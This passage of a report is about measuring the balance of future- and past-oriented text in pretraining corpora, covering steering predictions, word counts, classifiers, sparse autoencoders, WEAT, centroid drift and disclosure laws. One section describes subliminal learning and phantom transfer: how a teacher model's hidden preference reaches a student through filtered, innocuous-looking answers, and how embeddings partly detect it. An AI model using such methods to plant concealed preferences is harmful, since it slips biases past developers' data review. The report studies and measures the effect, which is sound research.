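| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction got the direction right for three of the four targets, while a keyword search and a check by GPT-4o detected none of them. The predicted sizes of the changes are less reliable. Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added activation and reported the best result, but the prediction still greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. The model's preference for New York City fell sharply, to 0.8%, even when they fine-tuned it on ordinary data. Fine-tuning on the biased data left that preference slightly higher than this control did.

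A prediction from the model's own activations supports a conclusion about that model because it measures how the data affect the model being trained. An embedding axis gives a dataset the same score whichever model is trained on it, although the same text can affect two models differently. The score also doesn't reflect what the model would have written anyway, so it can't distinguish data that would change the model from data that match what it already writes.

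These methods have limits too. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports on 24 models, each fine-tuned to have a different trait. Traits with opposite behaviour did not have opposite directions in the activations. All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosine similarity, largely because fine-tuning moved every model in a common direction. Future and past might not be opposite directions inside a model either, so steering should test both ends of the axis. These methods also need a trained model, so before pretraining begins a developer would have to use an earlier or smaller one.

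### Preferences that the subject matter doesn't reveal

The datasets in the Qwen3-14B experiment relied on subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes develops the same liking for cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that this training gradually installs a direction in the student's activations that closely matches the teacher's. In control runs, the match stayed at about 0.1.

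In phantom transfer, a model can pick up another model's hidden preference by training on ordinary text that model wrote, even when the two come from different developers. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied datasets in which a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the UK or Catholicism, gives short answers to ordinary requests. A filter removes every answer that explicitly refers to the preference. When they fine-tuned a Gemma model on filtered answers from a Qwen teacher, the success rate for passing on the preference ranged from 87% for the UK to 99% for Catholicism and New York City.

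Sorting these answers by subject would reveal nothing unusual, and scoring them on a future–past axis would probably not either. A trained model may therefore be unbalanced even when its training data has a balanced share on an axis.

Embeddings can still partly detect phantom transfer. Jürß and Liò embedded every answer with a small sentence-embedding model, subtracted the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then found the 20 terms closest to this average in a list of 780. When the clean answers came from the same teacher, the 20 terms included one related to the hidden preference in 97% of cases, with a false positive rate of 7%. The overall score was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.46 when they treated the teacher as unknown and used clean answers from other models.

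The signal is a small shift spread over thousands of answers. On an axis chosen to match the hidden topic, an average shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would raise the share of answers on one side from 50% to only 54%. That would be noticeable next to a clean version of the same dataset, but not on its own. The comparison also identifies only the topic, so a dataset that argued against the UK might look much like one that praised it. Each dataset in the study came entirely from a biased teacher and had a single target. Bias would be much harder to detect in a corpus with a few such documents among millions.

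### An experiment that would test the link

A direct test would be to train matched models on corpora that differ in their balance along one axis, then compare what the models write. For the past-future axis, a researcher could build three versions of a pretraining corpus, with 30%, 50% and 70% of the time-related documents about the future. People would have to read a random sample from each version to confirm these shares, because the researcher might otherwise be changing the amount of text about technology instead.

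The versions should have the same number of tokens and the same mix of sources, formats, lengths and topics. The researcher can do this by sampling within groups, for example by replacing a news article about last year's budget with one about next year's rather than with a page about software. The match won't be perfect, because documents on some subjects, such as archaeology, are almost always about the past. A fourth version, rebalanced just as strongly along an unrelated axis such as north–south, would show how much the outputs change when the researcher merely selects different documents.

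Several random seeds are essential. If a test of future and past varied between seeds as much as the CrowS-Pairs score did, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two versions would require roughly these numbers of models:

| True difference in the models' scores | Models needed per version |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 3 |
| 2 points | 7 |
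| 1 point | 24 |

The models should first continue openings that could lead to text about the past or the future, such as "The town council discussed". Readers who don't know which model wrote each continuation would label it as future, past, both or neither. Scoring the continuations with the original axis would be circular, because the embedding model would make the same mistakes on them as on the corpus. Separate tests should cover knowledge of history and attitudes towards the future, since a rebalanced corpus could change any one of these results without changing the others.

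Next, researchers should give every model the same instruction and preference training and repeat the tests, this time with requests from a log of real use. These results would address the third and fourth steps. If the outputs reflected the corpus's lean before this training but not after, rebalancing the pretraining text would do little for chatbot users, and the instruction data would deserve more attention.

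Fine-tuning an existing model on rebalanced prompts and answers would take far less compute, but it would only test the effect of fine-tuning data, and it would need a control run on unrebalanced data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for animals shifted even when the training data contained no intended preference, and that the preferences that were strongest at the start fluctuated most (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings). A model might likewise write more about the future after fine-tuning on any data, so the effect of rebalancing is the difference from the control.

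## What do other ways of measuring a corpus show?

Before running such an experiment, researchers would need to know how much text in each corpus concerns the future and how much concerns the past. A semantic axis is one way to estimate this. Of six other common methods, only four can answer the question:

| Method | What it measures | Can it show whether the future or the past has more text? |
|---|---|---|
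| Word and date counts | Chosen words, or years before and after a page's date | Yes, for explicit mentions |
| Trained classifier | Documents under each label | Yes, if "future" and "past" are among the labels |
| Labelling by a language model | Documents under each label in its instructions | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Documents in which a feature is active | Yes, if suitable features exist |
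| Association test | How closely two groups of words are linked | No |
| Embedding centroids | Distance between the average embeddings of two sets of texts | No, unless combined with an axis |

### Counting words and dates

The simplest method is to compare how often words such as "tomorrow" and "next year" occur with how often "yesterday" and "last year" do. A researcher who knows a page's date can also count the past and future years it mentions. For example, a page from 2020 that mentions 2015, 2019 and 2025 has two past years and one future year. Both counts need only one pass over the text and no graphics processor (GPU).

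Such counts miss anything that isn't on the word list, such as "The train leaves at nine", which may be about tomorrow. They can also include words used in another sense, such as "will" meaning a legal document. Counting years probably favours the past, because people write "in 2015" about finished events but seldom name the year of a plan. The same prompts could therefore lean towards the past by this count and towards the future on an axis. Page dates are unreliable too, since web archives record when they collected a page, which may be long after someone wrote it.

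Word counts work best with distinctive phrases. Thomas and colleagues tracked four expressions typical of chatbots, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", in two pretraining corpora. The expressions became much more frequent after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, as did the share of text that an automatic detector attributed to AI. Few people wrote "rich tapestry" before then, so even a crude count was enough to detect the change. Words about time are common in every period and every kind of text, so their counts are much harder to interpret.

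### Trained classifiers and language models

WebOrganizer, Wettig and colleagues' system for labeling pages by topic and format, has no label for the future, and its "History" topic is a poor measure of text about the past. That topic includes geography and detailed descriptions of tourist destinations. Each page also gets only one topic, so an article about last year's election would probably go under "Politics".

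Wettig and colleagues' method for training their classifier would also work for other labels, such as "future", "past", "both" and "neither". They used a language model with 8 billion parameters to label a million web pages and one with 405 billion to label 100,000, then trained a model with 140 million parameters to imitate those labels. On pages where the largest model was at least 75% confident, the smallest chose the same topic 93.5% of the time overall and 87.1% for its worst topic. These figures leave out the 14% of pages on which the largest model was less confident, and they measure agreement with that model, not with readers. Time could also be harder to label than topic.

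This small classifier is a fine-tuned embedding model. It has less than half as many parameters as UAE-Large-V1, the embedding model that the prompt study used for its axes, so it should take less compute per document. An axis takes less work to set up because it needs two sentences instead of a million labelled pages.

Labelling every document directly with a language model avoids training a classifier. The instructions can define "about the future" in detail and allow "neither" as an answer. The labels still need checking against readers' judgments, and the model has to process every document again for each new question.

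### Does the axis still save money?

De Dampierre and colleagues report that their axis needed a few seconds to process 10,000 prompts, while Mistral-7B, the language model they used as a check, took 15 minutes and 33 GB of memory on an A100 data-centre GPU. If the axis took five seconds, it was 180 times faster. At Mistral's rate of 0.09 seconds per prompt, labelling the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take one A100 about 11 years. The real figure would be higher because those documents are much longer than the prompts.

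The relative advantage should be smaller for long documents. A model's computation is roughly proportional to its parameter count and the number of tokens it processes. Mistral has about 20 times as many parameters as UAE-Large-V1, and it also has to process the labelling instructions with each text. Those instructions add a lot to a short prompt but little to a page of 1,500 tokens, so the gap for web pages is probably closer to 20 times than to 180. The gap nearly disappears with a large embedding model such as the 4-billion-parameter one that Thomas and colleagues used, since Mistral is less than twice that size.

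Prices for running language models change quickly, so the costs below assume $0.10 per million tokens for the language model and one-twentieth of that for the embedding model. These costs exclude the instructions and the short answers.

| Task | Tokens | Language model | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a random sample of 10,000 documents | 15 million | $1.50 | $0.08 |
| Label all of Olmo 3's pretraining text | 5.93 trillion | $593,000 | $30,000 |

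The method in the first row is enough to estimate what share of a corpus concerns the future. A random sample of 10,000 documents has a margin of sampling error of about one percentage point, however large the corpus is. Using the axis instead saves about a dollar but gives a less trustworthy estimate. The 9,333 prompts needed even less work, since a language model could label all of them in 15 minutes in 2024.

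The axis still has a large advantage when someone needs a score for every document, for example to filter a corpus or find rare texts, because each new axis takes very little computation once the embeddings exist. With 1,024 numbers per document and two bytes per number, embeddings for all of Olmo 3's pretraining text would take about 8 terabytes.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Mahran and Simbeck used on their small model of 37 novels, can also describe a corpus. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran texts through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and split its internal activations into 65,536 features. Another language model named each feature by comparing phrases that activated it with phrases that did not. A researcher can then count the documents that activate a feature.

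With suitable features for the future and the past, a document can count towards both or neither, whereas its axis score would be near zero in either case. Most long pages probably mention both the future and the past somewhere, so counting active tokens would be more informative than counting documents. A general feature may also stay inactive when a more specific one activates instead, which is called feature absorption. For example, a feature for future events might not activate on text about an upcoming wedding if another feature already covers wedding plans.

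In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues created 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, writing style and temporal framing, then grouped them by one property at a time. Using only the features relevant to each property recovered it more precisely than using ordinary embeddings, which mostly grouped the paragraphs by topic. This suggests that a time axis built from ordinary embeddings could fail, but doesn't prove it, because subtracting one pole from the other could isolate a distinction that clustering misses.

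Ordinary embeddings also tend to find texts about a property rather than texts that have it. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text that discussed corrupted memory, while the features returned one that repeated the same French phrase. Similarly, an essay on the idea of the future could score higher than a shopping list for Saturday on an axis built from "this is about the future".

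The features can also reveal things that nobody thought to look for. In the instruction data for Tulu 3, a chat model, Jiang and colleagues found that answers to some mathematics prompts contained "I hope it is correct". When they tested the trained model, it sometimes used the phrase in answers to programming questions. Someone choosing poles in advance would probably not have thought to look for this.

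Jiang and colleagues calculate that finding differences between datasets with language models alone costs two to eight times as much as using the features. Much of the saving comes from reusing the features in several comparisons. For a single question about time, running a 70-billion-parameter model over every document would take about ten times as much computing as labelling the documents with a 7-billion-parameter model.

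### Association tests on synthetic Hindi text

An association test uses word embeddings trained on the corpus itself. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two groups of target words, X and Y, using two groups of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w it computes

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b),

where a and b run over the words in A and B. The effect size is the average of s over X minus its average over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the target words. It lies between −2 and 2, and zero means no difference.

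Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, used this test on their own synthetic pretraining corpus. Language models wrote or translated its 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. The researchers tested a million samples of each style of Hindi text, and these were the highest effect sizes:

| Kind of bias | Style with the highest effect size | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | How-to guides | 1.73 |
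| Gender | Stories | 1.58 |
| Race | Blog posts | 1.51 |
| Caste | Texts written for an invented persona | 1.09 |

The synthetic text was less biased than its sources on at least one measure. For religion in textbook-style Hindi, the effect size was 1.43 in the original web documents and 1.14 in the text that models wrote from them. Replacing about 20 biased passages per target word with passages that reversed the stereotype lowered the effect size from 1.34 to 1.29. This is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that the approach is scalable, because they report both 1.34 and 1.14 for religion in synthetic textbook-style Hindi, a gap four times the size of the improvement. Retraining the embeddings several times on the same text would show how much of the improvement could be chance.

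The test takes fairly little compute because word embeddings are quick to train. Like other measures of association, though, it doesn't depend on how much text each subject has. It could show that a corpus links women with the past more closely than it links men with the past, but not whether the corpus has more text about the past.

### Embedding centroids and drift over time

Thomas and colleagues measured drift in three web corpora as the distance between each year's centroid (the average embedding of its texts) and the 2013 centroid. The drift appeared with all three embedding models they tried. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline are filtered quite differently, and the drift within a single corpus reached about half the distance between their 2013 centroids.

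The mix of topics and the mix of parts of speech also grew less like those of 2013 in almost every year. The topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage to pages within two links of a million popular websites. Changes in filtering probably explain little of the drift, because average quality scores stayed nearly constant in two of the corpora.

A distance shows that two sets of texts differ but not how. An axis can supply the direction. If all embeddings have length 1, the difference between two sets' average axis scores is

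(m₁ − m₂) · u,

where m₁ and m₂ are the centroids and u is the axis, rescaled to length 1. Suppose two centroids are 0.20 apart. If the line between them makes an angle of 80 degrees with the time axis, the average scores differ by 0.035. At 90 degrees, they don't differ at all. A large drift can therefore leave the balance between future and past on the axis unchanged, and a difference of 0.035 could still come from a changed offset.

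Centroids take about as little compute as an axis, since both need one embedding per document, and a sample from each year is enough. They are most useful for detecting that a corpus may have changed. A large distance between the centroids of last year's corpus and this year's is a good reason to read some documents from each.

### A classifier checked by readers

Deas and colleagues used a classifier developed on Twitter posts to estimate how much African American Language appears in 12 pretraining corpora. The variety was underrepresented in all 12 relative to the make-up of the US population. Its share of documents was highest in RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering, and lowest (0.0009%) in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

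Before judging the quality of the texts from C4, the study's three readers checked whether the classifier had flagged them correctly:

| Classifier's probability | Flagged texts in C4 | Share in which readers found features of the variety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

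The texts to which the classifier gave the highest probabilities were the least likely to be classified correctly. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne, which a classifier that relies on vocabulary scores as typical of the variety. Weighting the probability bands by size gives a confirmation rate of about 42%. That rate isn't enough to correct the published shares, because the classifier must also have missed some texts, and nobody counted those.

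The readers also judged that 51% of the confirmed texts in the filtered version of C4 were probably not written by native speakers. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the variety on social media. About 12% of the flagged documents in this version shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk. A developer who raised the variety's share by adding more flagged pages would add a lot of spam and song lyrics.

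Filtering may cause some of the shortage. Of 16 automatic filters that Deas and colleagues tested on web text, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Changing those filters might help more than searching for extra pages.

### Using an axis as a search tool

Since an axis is cheap but unreliable for single documents, its best use may be to find candidates for people or a stronger model to judge. Suppose a researcher wants texts about life in the 22nd century from a corpus of a million documents. The researcher scores every document on an axis, then reads a random 250 of the 10,000 with the highest scores and a random 250 of the rest:

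| Group | Documents | Read | Relevant | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 250 | 100 | 4,000 |
| All others | 990,000 | 250 | 1 | 3,960 |

The search finds far more relevant texts than random sampling would: 101, compared with about four in a purely random sample of 500. But the estimate of how many remain in the other documents depends on a single text, and its 95% interval runs from about 100 to 22,000. To estimate the total, including what the search missed, the researcher needs to read many more of the low-scoring documents.

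The axis also determines which relevant documents are easy to find. If it favours essays about technology, the 100 examples will mostly be essays about technology, and the researcher may misjudge how people write about the distant future. Using several search methods reduces this risk. When Jiang and colleagues searched for texts with particular properties, combining ordinary embeddings with sparse autoencoder features worked better than using either alone.

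A language model can do most of the judging if readers have checked its labels on a sample. This costs much less than labelling every document, because the expensive model processes only a few thousand of them.

### What disclosure rules provide

All of these methods need access to the training text. Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data for GPT-4o or Llama 3, so they included open corpora that imitate commercial ones.

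EU and California laws require AI developers to summarize their training data but not to release the text itself, so outsiders still can't measure how much of it concerns the future or the past. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. According to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, this duty took effect in August 2025 and the official template is modest. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* notes that the template covers every stage of training but accepts broad ranges instead of exact figures for size and composition. California's AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of the datasets. The AI company xAI sued to stop its enforcement (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026), and LawAI reports that the case is now before a federal appeals court. Such summaries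 can show where data came from and roughly how much there is, which helps with questions about copyright and privacy.
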